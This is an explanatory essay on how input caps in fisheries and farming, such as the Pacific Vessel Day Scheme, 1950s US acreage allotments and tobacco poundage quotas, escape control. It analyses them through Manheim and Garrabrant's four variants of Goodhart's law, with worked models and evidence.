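# Input caps and the four variants of Goodhart's law in fisheries, farming and AI systems

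## Limits on inputs and the four variants of Goodhart's law

An input cap limits a measurable input to restrain an outcome that is harder to measure or control. A fisheries authority that wants to protect a tuna stock can count the days boats spend at sea far more easily than it can count fish, so it limits days. A government that wants a smaller wheat harvest can measure fields long before the grain is ripe, so it limits acres. AI developers also cap inputs, such as the number of tokens (fragments of words) a model may process in one task.

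Input caps often restrain the outcome less than regulators expected. People obey the cap but change other things that affect the outcome, for example by fishing with better gear or spreading more fertilizer on the acres they may still plant. Such failures look like cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical relation tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The law covers at least four different mechanisms, so citing it is not enough to explain why one cap failed or to predict how the next one will.

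The capped input is the quantity that the rule limits. A free input is anything that affects the outcome but that the rule does not limit. The goal is what the rule-maker wants, and the proxy is the measured quantity that stands in for it.

### Fishing days in the western Pacific

The Vessel Day Scheme limits tuna fishing by purse seiners, vessels that surround a school of fish with a long net and draw the bottom shut. Eight Pacific island states run it through the office of the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA): the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), which contains the current rules, gives the states' objective as the highest net economic return from the sustainable use of the tuna. To achieve this, the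 states commit to keeping purse seine fishing in their waters at an agreed level.

The level is the Total Allowable Effort, the maximum number of fishing days for all licensed purse seiners in the states' exclusive economic zones (the waters in which a coastal state controls fishing). The states set it at an annual meeting for the following calendar year, then divide it into national shares using a confidential formula. A state may transfer days to another state or put them into a common pool, but it may not carry unused days into the next year. If a state exceeds its share by fewer than 100 days, it loses that number from the next year's share. For a larger overshoot, it loses 120 percent of the excess.

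Vessel operators buy the days, either from one state under a bilateral agreement or through arrangements that several states share. A fishing day is any calendar day, or part of one, that a purse seiner spends outside port in one of the zones, unless the operator can show that the vessel did no fishing, for an accepted reason such as bad weather, a breakdown or transit with the gear stowed. Each vessel transmits its position at least once an hour. A fishing day counts as half a day for a vessel under 50 meters long, one day for a vessel of 50 to 80 meters, and a day and a half for a longer vessel. Time in a state's archipelagic waters, the seas enclosed by its own islands, does not count.

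The states know that the day count does not reflect how much a vessel catches in a day. Their rules define effort creep as a rise in average effective fishing effort per fishing day, and require a briefing on it at the annual meeting. If effort creep occurs, the states must keep it from harming the fishery. PNA says they could add controls on vessel length, vessel capacity, the size of the wells that hold the catch, and fish aggregating devices, which are floating objects under which tuna gather. The day limit leaves all of these inputs unrestricted except length, which already affects the count through the weights. The rules define placing aggregating devices as a fishing activity, but a day on which a vessel only sets them out or collects them can still qualify as a non-fishing day, subject to a check against the observer's report.

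### Acreage allotments under the 1938 Act

In the United States, the Agricultural Marketing Act of 1929 supported farm prices without limiting production. Higher prices encourage farmers to grow more and consumers to buy less, so a government that supports prices this way accumulates stocks and expense. *Effectiveness of Acreage Reduction Programs*, a review by Ericksen and Collins, two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, describes how policymakers responded with acreage controls in the Agricultural Adjustment Acts of 1933 and 1938.

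Under the 1938 Act the Secretary of Agriculture had to proclaim marketing quotas for wheat, rice, corn, cotton or tobacco when supplies were excessive. For wheat, that meant a supply above 135 percent of total use. Growers then voted in a referendum, and if two-thirds approved, the quota bound every producer of the crop. The quotas usually worked by limiting acreage, but lawmakers spoke of "marketing" because the Supreme Court had earlier struck down controls on production. Officials divided the national acreage they wanted among farms according to each farm's past acreage, and each farm's share was its allotment. Growers who planted or marketed more than their quota faced stiff penalties, while the government raised price supports to compensate growers for the restriction.

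From 1954 to 1958, marketing quotas applied to wheat and cotton, while corn had only acreage allotments. Without a quota, a farmer could plant beyond the allotment without penalty but lost price and income support by doing so. The cap on corn was therefore a condition of aid, while the caps on wheat and cotton were closer to prohibitions. Legislation also often set a minimum below which officials could not reduce a crop's acreage, however large the surplus.

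The goal in each case was a supply that the market could absorb at the supported price, and the program capped the area planted with one named crop. Farmers could still choose which fields to plant and how much seed, fertilizer and labor to use on them. Ericksen and Collins note that the old allotments and quotas, unlike the programs of the 1980s, generally did not require farmers to take land out of productive use, so farmers could generally use the land that an allotment released.

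### Goodhart's statement and the popular saying

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as a specialist in monetary economics. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), a professional memoir, recounts the episode behind the law. Around 1970 he and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relation between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew much faster than the relation predicted from incomes and interest rates, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

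Goodhart noticed that similar relations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always concerned the definition of money that the central bank had adopted as its preferred indicator. He put the observation into a half-joking footnote in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing in essence that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity to control something, the regularity tends to collapse. The paper deals mainly with the troubles of the monetary system that Britain adopted in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), in a bibliography of its conference volumes, identifies the paper as the first reference to the law, and Goodhart (1984) reprinted it in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

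Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, trace the popular version of the law to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, following Keith Hoskin, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is about the measure, and it suits examination grades or hospital waiting times, where people push the number as far as they can and it gradually stops reflecting the quality of the teaching or care.

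An input cap works differently, because people obey it and have no reason to maximize anything about it. A fishing company uses the days it has bought and stops. The count of days can remain as accurate as it was before the rule, but the relation between days and catch breaks down. Goodhart's own statement is about this kind of relation, so it fits a cap more closely than Strathern's does.

Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a small example of the difference. Suppose sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and a government worried about population growth restricts ring sales. Ring sales fall as intended and the sales figures are correct, but births continue much as before because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Steele also quotes Goodhart's reason for expecting such failures. Past relations depended on the policy in force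 at the time, so nobody can count on them once the policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting, but in his version forecasters can avoid the problem by building people's likely reactions to the new policy into their models.

Goodhart had practical experience of caps too. Britain had limited lending by its main banks more or less continuously since 1939, and by his account the limits became less effective over time as credit moved to channels outside the controlled banks. Late in 1973 the government wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates, and Goodhart helped design a new limit on the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. A colleague named it the "corset", and Goodhart thought it worked rather well at first.

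Strathern's version is relevant to input caps because people can also manipulate the count itself. Hood and Piotrowska studied limits on categories of British public spending, drawing on more than 100 interviews and three case studies. They found that officials moved spending into whichever category had the more favorable rules, so the reported figure for a limited category, such as administration costs, could diverge from the true one. A vessel operator who claims a non-fishing day with little justification does something similar. But a cap can fail even when everyone reports every day and acre honestly, which Strathern's version does not cover.

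### The four variants

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops the proposal with simple models. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal, G, and its proxy, M. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, illustrates all four variants with examples about height and basketball.

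**Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Anyone who selects cases with a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise, so G will on average be lower than M suggests. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, the expected G is exactly half of M. Selection still works, because a higher M still means a higher G on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact proxy. In the basketball example, height helps, but the best player is only 6'3", and a seven-footer picked at random from people in their twenties would probably play worse.

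**Extremal.** The relation between proxy and goal holds over the range that people have observed and fails outside it. In a simple model the relation changes at a threshold a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a
G = M + y when M > a

An observer who estimates x perfectly from data below the threshold will still be wrong by the difference between x and y after pushing M above it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk, so a trend line fitted to ordinary basketball players would not have predicted how well he could play.

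**Causal.** Proxy and goal move together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Suppose a third factor, X, drives both:

M ← X → G

If someone sets M directly, X and G do not change. A person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and start practicing, which improves their skill but not their height. This variant requires an intervention. If a scout only picks good players from an existing crowd, those players will be taller than average. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the causal variant can occur even when a regulator misunderstands nothing, because the intervention itself can alter the relation. Their example is a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and puts up so many that they slow the wind.

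**Adversarial.** A second agent has its own goal, W, which competes with G for the same resources. The agent knows that the regulator selects on M, so it makes high values of M coincide with high values of W rather than high values of G. For instance, aspiring professional players may lie about their height.

The adversarial variant can overlap with the others. The second agent can cause the collapse by making the noise worse, by pushing the proxy outside the range observed before or by intervening on the causes, so one failure can be both adversarial and causal. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. They also divide the extremal, causal and adversarial variants into subtypes.

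### A cap in the formal frame

Manheim and Garrabrant set their definitions in a simple formal frame. A system can be in any of a set S of possible states. The goal G(s) assigns to each state s a number for how good that state is by the regulator's lights. The regulator lacks the knowledge to act on G(s) and acts on the proxy M(s) instead. It chooses a threshold c and permits only the states for which

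M(s) ≥ c

These permitted states form a region A within S.

An input cap is a special case. Let x(s) be the amount of the capped input in state s, and let the proxy be its negative, M(s) = −x(s). The condition M(s) ≥ c then means the same as x(s) ≤ −c, so a limit of 800 days corresponds to c = −800. For a farm under a wheat allotment, x(s) is simply the area planted to wheat. For the Vessel Day Scheme it is a weighted sum:

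x(s) = ½ × days of vessels under 50 m + days of vessels of 50 to 80 m + 1½ × days of vessels over 80 m

Neither the island states nor the US government wanted output to fall to zero, so the goal G(s) cannot equal minus the catch or minus the harvest everywhere. But when output exceeds what the rule-maker wants, less output is better, so G(s) can equal minus the output in that range.

In the opening version of the frame, the regulator is the only actor, and it marks out the permitted region without anyone picking a state within it. Under an input cap, fishing companies and farmers choose among the permitted states, and they choose by their own profit, which is neither G nor M. Economists call this a principal-agent arrangement, in which one party sets the terms and another acts under them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a published reply to Garrabrant's original proposal, criticizes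 the four variants for leaving several such cases in the background, and argues that these need not all count as adversarial. It also denies that the regressional variant is an instance of Goodhart's law at all.

A second actor also changes what gets optimized. In the basketball examples, someone seeks ever higher values of the proxy. Under a cap, the pressure on M ends at c, because a company that has cut its days to the limit gains nothing by cutting further. The regulator determines how extreme the proxy becomes by setting c, and the company puts its ingenuity into the free inputs.

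Suppose a fleet fishes 1,000 days a year and catches 20 tonnes a day, or 20,000 tonnes in all. An authority that wants a smaller catch limits the fleet to 800 days and, based on past experience, expects it to catch 16,000 tonnes. That is the result if the fleet still catches 20 tonnes a day. If it catches 23 tonnes a day, the total is 18,400 tonnes, and the limit achieves only 40 percent of the intended reduction. At 25 tonnes a day, the total returns to 20,000 tonnes. M(s) is −800 in all three states, so the rule permits them equally, and the fleet's owners decide which one occurs.

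## Using more of what the rule leaves free: the causal variant

Suppose the fleet with a limit of 800 days reaches 23 tonnes a day because its owners fit larger nets. Days at sea cause catch, and so does gear. The limit changes days directly, and it changes gear through the owners, who decide how to equip their boats once they know how many days they have:

limit → days → catch
limit → owners' choice → gear → catch

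An authority that expects 16,000 tonnes has allowed for the upper path and overlooked the lower one.

Whether this is the causal variant of Goodhart's law depends on the definition. Garrabrant's original 2017 proposal limited the variant to correlations that are not causal, such as the one between wedding rings and births. Input caps do not fit that definition, because planted acres do produce wheat. Manheim and Garrabrant's broader 2018 definition fits better, because it includes cases in which the regulator's intervention changes the relationship, as when windmills slow the wind. The day limit qualifies only if owners bought the larger nets because of it.

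The causal variant requires an intervention, so selecting past cases does not produce it. If an authority searched old logbooks for years in which the fleet happened to fish 800 days, it would find catches near 16,000 tonnes. When the authority cuts the fleet to 800 days, the catch is 18,400 tonnes because the owners respond to the rule.

The 2018 paper has a name for the missing arrow. An "ignored additional cause" is a factor that affects the goal, or the metric, and that the regulator's model omits. Where it affects the goal, the simple model is:

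Goal = Metric + X + noise

Here the metric does cause the goal, as fishing days cause catch, and X stands for gear. This becomes an example of the causal variant when somebody changes X on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant do not count the effect as causal if the regulator only selects among existing cases. X then either acts as extra noise, which worsens the regressional variant, or makes the regulator's formula too simple for the range in which it is used, which is a form of the extremal variant.

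The paper calls such a case the "normal cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the regulator offers an incentive tied to the metric, and the agent raises the metric by changing an additional cause that had been constant or unobserved. A fisher under a day limit also changes a neglected cause, but that change raises the catch and leaves the day count alone. The rule also offers the fisher no reward and only removes an option. None of the paper's subtypes matches an input cap exactly. The closest involves an ignored additional cause of the goal, which the fisher controls.

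Regulators can make this mistake even when they know that gear matters. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a later attempt to classify these failures, distinguishes between causal models that were wrong from the start and those that have gone out of date. It adds a "non-interference failure", in which the model describes the world correctly but omits the effect of the modeler's own action. An authority that has never thought about nets has a wrong model, while one that knows about nets but assumes that owners will keep their current ones commits a non-interference failure. The same problem can arise in machine learning. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude that a system that learns from causally related data but ignores the causal structure can end up with a proxy that departs from the true goal.

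### How much of the cap survives

A small model shows how far substitution can weaken a cap. Let E be the capped input and X a free one, and let output be

Q = 20√(E + X)

A unit of E costs 1 unit of output and a unit of X costs 1.25. The two inputs do the same job and E is cheaper, so without a cap the owner uses no X. The owner adds E until one more unit produces only as much as it costs, which happens when 10/√E = 1. E is then 100 and output is 200.

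Now a regulator caps E at 50. If the owner changed nothing else, output would fall to 20√50, or about 141. But one more unit of X would now add 1.41 to output and cost 1.25, so the owner buys X until 10/√(50 + X) = 1.25. At that point E + X = 64, so X is 14 and output is 160. Output has fallen by 40, about two thirds of the expected 59.

The extra X raises the owner's profit only slightly, from 91.4 to 92.5, but it undoes nearly 19 units of the restraint the regulator had achieved. A regulator therefore cannot assume that people will ignore small gains.

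Tightening the cap further makes production more expensive without reducing output. For any cap below 64, the owner buys just enough X to bring the total back to 64, so output stays at 160 even if the regulator bans E altogether. Each unit of X costs 0.25 more than the unit of E it replaces. But if X cost 1.42 or more, the owner would buy none of it at a cap of 50, and output would fall to 141 as planned.

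A different technology gives the opposite result. Let output be

Q = √(EX)

with X costing half a unit of output, and suppose the number of licenses has held the fleet at E = 100. Owners add X until ½√(E/X) = ½, so they always use as much X as E. They start with 100 of each and an output of 100. When the regulator halves E, the owners also halve X, and output falls to 50. Had they kept X at 100, output would have been 71. The cap works in full, and the owners' adjustment makes it stronger.

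The two cases differ in how the capped input affects the usefulness of the free one. In the first, a shortage of E makes another unit of X more valuable. In the second, E and X work together, and a shortage of E makes X less valuable, as a net is worth less to a boat that spends more of the year in port. For given prices, the owner's response is

dX/dE = −Q_EX / Q_XX

where Q_XX is the rate at which the extra output from X changes as X grows, and Q_EX the rate at which it changes as E grows. Q_XX is negative when returns diminish, so the response has the same sign as Q_EX. Expressed in percentages, the response is the elasticity of intensity: the percentage change in the free input when the capped input rises by 1 percent. A negative value means that people replace the capped input with the free one, and a positive value means that they cut both. It is −3.6 in the first example, at the cap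 of 50, and +1 in the second.

The usual measures of substitution can mislead here. In the second example, a producer could keep output constant with less E and more X, so the inputs are substitutes in the ordinary sense, yet the cap works fully. In *Input Controls in a Fishery*, Dupont (1990) objects to applying conventional elasticities to regulated fleets because they come from models in which firms choose every input freely. The conventional elasticity is the elasticity of intensity multiplied by the capped input's own-price elasticity, so it can be much larger than the elasticity of intensity. Dupont cites Dale Squires's estimates for New England trawlers, which were unregulated at the time. The conventional elasticity between capital and labor was 0.73, and capital's own-price elasticity was −2.82, so the elasticity of intensity would be only about −0.26.

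Both examples also hold prices fixed, and a cap that works may raise them. Suppose buyers in the second example spend the same total whatever the price. When E falls by half, the price of output rises by 41 percent, owners keep X at 100, and output falls to 71 instead of 50. If buyers cut back less than this when the price rises, owners use more X than before. Competition within the fleet can also lead owners to use more of the uncapped inputs. *Development of methods and information to support the assessment of economic performance* (Kompas, Grafton and colleagues, 2009), a report on Australia's federally managed fisheries, describes a "race to fish" in which owners buy bigger engines and better gear to take fish before their rivals do. *Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery* (Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart, 2011) uses data on Alaskan pollock to simulate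 a fishery with limits on capital and season length. Profits depended on how easily an unrestricted input could replace capital, and they sometimes rose and then fell, or the reverse, as prices changed.

### Prawn trawlers and salmon boats

A fisheries authority therefore cannot predict from theory alone what its fleet will do. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, one of the better-documented cases, the regulator controlled a measure that combined vessel size and engine capacity from 1985 to 2001. It left headrope length free. The headrope is the rope along the upper edge of a trawl net's mouth, and its length limits how wide the net can open. *Technical efficiency effects of input controls* (Kompas, Nhu Che and Grafton, 2003) used records of individual vessels from 1990 to 2000 to estimate a production frontier, the largest catch that a given set of inputs could yield, and measured how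 far each vessel fell short of it.

Over the decade, fishers moved from the regulated inputs to the unregulated one. Vessels with more of the controlled hull and engine capacity were more efficient, and those with longer headropes were less so. As in the first example, owners turned to an unregulated input that does the job less well. Average efficiency fell as the restrictions tightened, but that timing is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar trawlers under no such rules would be. The finding also concerns waste, and does not show how much of the intended cut in fishing the longer headropes undid. In their 2009 report, Kompas and colleagues found that input controls were still causing considerable losses of efficiency in the fishery, even after managers had begun to target the catch that would earn the most profit over time.

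British Columbia's salmon fishery gave a mixed result. The Canadian government limited the number of vessels from 1969 and in effect capped each vessel's tonnage from 1971. It wanted to protect resource rent, the profit that remains when fish are cheap to catch relative to their market value, which competing boats tend to use up on equipment. Dupont used a 1982 survey of fishermen to estimate elasticities of intensity for four types of boat. The estimates for two of them were:

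| Free input | Seine boats | Gillnet-troll boats |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Fuel | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Gear | −0.43 | 1.61 |

On these figures, a seine boat with 10 percent less tonnage would carry about 4 percent more gear. Gillnet-troll boats, which use both gillnets and towed lines, would use less labor, fuel and gear if their tonnage were cut, so they would not offset the cap. Boats that only trolled resembled the seine boats, and boats that only used gillnets resembled the gillnet-troll boats.

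The cap therefore worked for two of the four boat types, but those two landed only 38 percent of the catch. Seiners landed another 38 percent with 8 percent of the fleet's vessels. The estimates are rough because the seine sample contained 21 boats and the gear figure of −0.43 has a standard error of 0.25. Still, boats with different equipment responded in opposite ways to the same rule in the same waters and the same year, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that input caps fail. Dupont nonetheless concluded in *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (1991), the journal version of the study, that the results cast doubt on the usefulness of input controls.

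Dupont's companion paper, *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, describes two ways a fishery can lose profit besides input substitution. Its fleet can have more boats than it needs, or the wrong mix of boat types. Dupont questions whether fisheries policy was wise to have concentrated on substitution.

A limit on one input can achieve much of its intended effect when the unrestricted inputs are poor substitutes for it. Evidence of substitution in one fleet is a guide to another only if the two use similar equipment.

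### Fertilizer and crop switching

The American acreage allotments of the 1950s are often cited as an example of the same response on land. Farmers who could not plant more acres are said to have used more fertilizer on the acres they had. The totals seem to support this. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Economic Effects of Acreage Control Programs in the 1950's* (1962) reports that the plant nutrients in farmers' fertilizer rose from 4.4 million tons in 1950 to 6.6 million in 1960. It estimates that each ton of nutrients added at least as much to output as 10 harvested acres. On that basis, the increase added as much output as at least 22 million harvested acres.

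But the same review contains evidence against the story. Between 1950 and 1954, nutrients per acre rose by 70 percent on crops without marketing quotas and by only 20 percent on the crops with quotas (wheat, cotton, rice, peanuts and tobacco). The reviewers thought that attempts to make up for lost acres with fertilizer or other intensive methods had little effect on the quota crops' yields. Growers of cotton, tobacco, peanuts and rice had fertilized heavily for years and had limited room to add more. The quota crops' yields rose mainly between 1953 and 1955, when farmers kept their best land in those crops.

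Fertilizer was also a good buy for farmers whose acreage was not capped. A ton of nutrients cost about $175 and, in the late 1950s, added as much output as about 25 acres, so it was cheaper than renting more land at anything above $7 an acre. The USDA Economic Research Service concluded that the programs had very little influence on long-term trends in farm inputs, so most of the 2.2 million extra tons cannot count as a response to the caps.

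Crop switching is a clearer response. Between 1952 and 1955, as the allotments returned, farmers took 33 million acres out of the quota crops and added 25 million acres to others, mainly oats, barley, sorghum, soybeans and flaxseed. Output of the quota crops fell by 12 percent, but total crop production rose. The timing and the choice of crops suggest that the allotments caused the switch, although farmers were also planting more soybeans because the market for them was growing.

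Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. Wheat acreage fell by about 30 percent from 1952 to 1955, and wheat production fell almost as much, so anyone concerned only with wheat could be satisfied in 1955. But the government was also buying surplus corn and other feed grains. Farmers in the western half of the country moved about 12 million acres from wheat and cotton into feed grains, which accounted for about a quarter of the rise in feed grain output from 1952 to 1960. That land produced about 12 million tons a year, roughly equal to the annual growth in feed grain stocks.

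Congress tried to close this gap with the Soil Bank, which from 1956 paid farmers to leave land idle. At first a farmer could put wheat acres into the program's one-year reserve and plant more of something else on other fields. In 1958 officials also required participants to reduce the combined acreage of the crops the program covered. Wheat land in the reserve fell from 12.8 million acres to 5.3 million. The stricter rule was only part of the reason, because a drought had ended and a new ceiling on payments applied. But when a program is voluntary, farmers can avoid a wider restriction by staying out.

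Farmers also replaced some of the land they idled. In 1960 the Soil Bank held 28.6 million acres, but the harvested area was only 12 million acres smaller than in 1955. Fewer crops failed, and farmers harvested land that had been in pasture, fallow or soil-improving crops. They also did not cut back on purchases. New Mexico had 35 percent of its cropland in the program by 1960, the highest share of any state, yet its farmers' production expenses rose by nearly 40 percent in five years. Nationally, about half of such increases came from higher prices and half from larger quantities.

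### Wider caps

If people get around a cap by using more of an uncapped input, the obvious remedy is to cap that input too. The USDA Economic Research Service argued that land retirement programs would control output better if they also limited other inputs. At market rents, cropland made up at most 10 percent of the annual value of all farm inputs, so acreage programs left at least 90 percent unrestricted.

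Regulators can combine several inputs in one composite unit, so that people can't escape the cap simply by trading one input for another. In the first example above, a cap of 50 on E + X would bring output down to 141. The weights need not be exact. If each unit of X counted as half a unit of E, the owner would still buy no X, because giving up half a unit of E for each unit of X would cost more than it earned. But the regulator has to know that X exists and be able to measure it. The Australian prawn regulator already used a composite of hull and engine, but it didn't include headropes, and the fishers lengthened them.

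Dupont suggests that a regulator could estimate elasticities of intensity before choosing which inputs to cap, and then restrict those that have few substitutes or whose elasticities are zero or positive. On the salmon figures, tonnage was a reasonable choice for gillnet-troll boats but a poor one for seiners. However, the estimates come from the equipment that people use now, so they leave out devices that nobody has yet invented or that were too expensive before the cap.

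### Capping the output

An output quota limits the catch or harvest directly, so using more of the unrestricted inputs no longer lets anyone sell more. It can also make the same output cheaper to produce. In the first example, an owner producing 160 units spends 67.5 under a cap of 50 on E, but under an output quota of 160 uses 64 units of E and spends 64. Economists often prefer quotas for this reason. Liese and Crosson (2023), in *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes*, explain that effort limits restrain fishing by making it more expensive, whereas catch shares, which divide a total harvest among fishers, leave each fisher free to keep costs down. Dupont recommended that regulators reconsider British Columbia's input controls and plan to replace them with transferable vessel quotas or royalty taxes, but conceded that quotas would meet political opposition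 and that taxes would encourage illegal landings.

American tobacco is a rare case in which the same producers worked under both kinds of rule. Until 1965, the program limited the acres on which each farm could grow flue-cured tobacco, a type used in cigarettes. *Public Law 89-12* (1965) authorized limits on pounds as well, if more than two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. The new system set a national quota in pounds and divided it by a target yield to obtain a national acreage. Each farm kept an acreage allotment and also received a quota in pounds. Growers could exceed their quotas by up to 10 percent without a penalty, but the excess reduced their later quotas.

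If the acreage limit had encouraged growers to get more from each acre, yields should have fallen or grown more slowly once the pound quota replaced it as the effective limit. Foster and Babcock (1990) tested this in *The Effect of Government Policy on Flue-Cured Tobacco Yields*, using records from ten North Carolina counties for 1940 to 1987 and allowing for rainfall in May, June and July. Statewide, tobacco yields grew by 3.8 percent a year through 1964 and by 0.8 percent a year afterward. The state's corn yields showed no comparable break. In the county data, Foster and Babcock rejected a smooth trend across 1965 and found evidence of both an immediate drop in tobacco yields and slower growth afterward. They later estimated the drop at 12 percent in *Commodity Policy, Price Incentives, and the Growth in Per-Acre Yields* (1993).

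A slowdown could also have come from plant breeding, because the gains from earlier advances may have run out or because a program of minimum standards for new tobacco varieties had begun in 1964. Foster and Babcock reply that new varieties take years to spread, so neither explanation accounts for a sudden drop in 1965.

Davis and Ihnen, in *Organization of Tobacco Farms Under Acreage and Acreage-Poundage Control Programs*, compared surveys of farmers in one part of North Carolina from 1964 and 1967 and found only minor changes in how they farmed. Growers changed varieties, planted slightly fewer plants per acre and used slightly less fertilizer, but kept using most new chemicals as before. Several small changes and a switch of variety might add up to 12 percent, but a large shift in any one input is unlikely, given the surveys.

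The drop also overstates how much the acreage limit had raised yields. A pound quota gives growers a new reason to spend less on each acre, because tobacco beyond the quota brings a penalty or a smaller quota later. The comparison is between two caps, with no period free of controls as a baseline. Even so, it is better evidence than the national fertilizer totals, because it follows one crop through a change in the rule.

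Quotas can fail in other ways. In Australia's south-east trawl fishery, which had transferable quotas, Kompas and colleagues found that managers had until recently set total catches far above the most profitable level, with many limits so high that they restrained nobody. A more basic problem is that a quota usually counts the fish a boat lands, while the stock depends on all the fish it kills. A crew with room for 10 more tonnes earns most by filling it with large, valuable fish and throwing the small ones back, often dead. Boats that catch several species together may also discard whatever exceeds the limit for one of them, as New England trawlers did under the quotas of the late 1970s. Landings then become a proxy too, because the rule leaves crews free to kill fish without landing them.

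The tobacco law allowed for a milder form of this problem. A farmer who can sell only a limited number of pounds will sell the best leaf first, so the law let the Secretary of Agriculture exempt some low-grade tobacco, up to 5 percent of a farm's quota, if the market needed it. The problem is milder than in fishing because leaf left in the barn does not reduce the next crop, while a dead fish thrown overboard is lost to the stock.

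## Giving up the worst land first: the regressional variant

A farmer who has to plant fewer acres chooses which ones to give up. Suppose a farm has five one-acre fields that yield 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 bushels of wheat, or 200 in all, and a program requires the farmer to idle one. If officials pick the field at random, output falls by 40 bushels on average, or 20 percent, the same as the cut in land. If the farmer chooses to idle the worst field, output falls by only 20 bushels, or 10 percent. The average yield on the planted fields rises from 40 bushels to 45, even though the farmer works them exactly as before.

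When farmers take land out of production, output can fall by a smaller proportion than acreage. Agricultural economists call the difference slippage, and they call the part caused by differences between fields land-quality slippage. Land-quality slippage looks like a case of the regressional variant, because acreage is an imperfect measure of the harvest and the program goes wrong because of that imperfection. Whether it is one depends on how the error enters the selection of fields.

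### Selecting on noise

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional variant, the proxy M is the goal G plus noise. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, the expected goal for a given value of M is

E[G | M] = μ + r(M − μ), with r = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_N²)

Here μ is the average of G, and σ_G² and σ_N² are the variances of G and the noise. The fraction r is the part of an unusually high reading that is real. It is one half when G and the noise have equal variance, and it approaches 1 as the noise disappears.

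An input cap could fail through the regressional variant alone. Suppose a fleet has 100 vessels that fish an average of 200 days a year. The number of days each vessel fishes in a normal year varies across the fleet with a standard deviation of 20 days, and luck with weather and breakdowns adds separate variation with a standard deviation of 20 days. To reduce fishing, the authority retires the ten vessels that recorded the most days last year. They recorded about 250 days each, so the authority expects to remove 2,500 days. But half of their lead over the average was luck, and in a normal year they fish about 225 days each. Retiring them therefore removes about 2,250 days, and fishing falls by about 11 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

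Nobody reacts to the rule here. The remaining owners fish as before, and the owners of the retired vessels did not choose to be on the list. The authority has also done better than chance, since retiring ten vessels at random would have removed only 2,000 days. It can correct the forecast in advance if it knows how much of the variation is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics provides the correction. The authority could also rank vessels by their three-year average, which would raise r from one half to three quarters.

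This mildness is why *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* does not count the regressional variant as Goodhart's law. The proxy was imperfect before anyone used it, and selection has not made it a worse guide. On that view, the authority faces an ordinary margin of error rather than a breakdown in the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

Selecting on a noisy score can do more harm when a few errors are enormous. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates best-of-N selection, in which a program scores N candidate answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the scoring errors followed a normal distribution, the winner's true quality never fell as N rose to 512. With heavy-tailed errors, which include many more extreme values, quality typically rose and then declined because a candidate with a huge error beat the good ones. Errors in recorded fishing days cannot be that large, since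 no vessel can log more than 365 days in a year.

### The farmer picks the error

The five fields can be written in the same form. Each yields

output = 40 + e

where e is +20, +10, 0, −10 or −20. A program that counts acres treats every field as worth 40 bushels, so e is the error in its proxy. When officials draw lots, e averages zero. When the farmer chooses, e is −20.

In the fishing example, luck affected the selection because it was part of the number by which the authority ranked the vessels. The five fields are one acre each, so choosing among them by acreage would amount to drawing lots. The error enters only because the farmer knows each field's yield and chooses by it. The result is worse than a lottery, whereas selection on a proxy with normal noise is better than one. Land-quality slippage therefore needs an imperfect proxy, as the regressional variant does, but chance plays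 no part in it. The broad definition of the causal variant could also cover it, because the mix of land under the crop changes in response to the rule.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "non-causal cobra effect", in which a regulator rewards an agent for the metric and the agent's own selection then makes regressional effects worse. They classify it under the adversarial variant. A program that pays farmers for each idled acre fits the description well, since farmers earn the payment by idling their least valuable acres.

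Economists call this adverse selection: one party makes the same offer to everyone, and the people it least wants are more likely to accept. For example, health insurance sold at a single price attracts the sick. This usually happens because the party making the offer cannot see a difference that the other side can. Here, farmers know how much their land yields, but officials who count acres do not.

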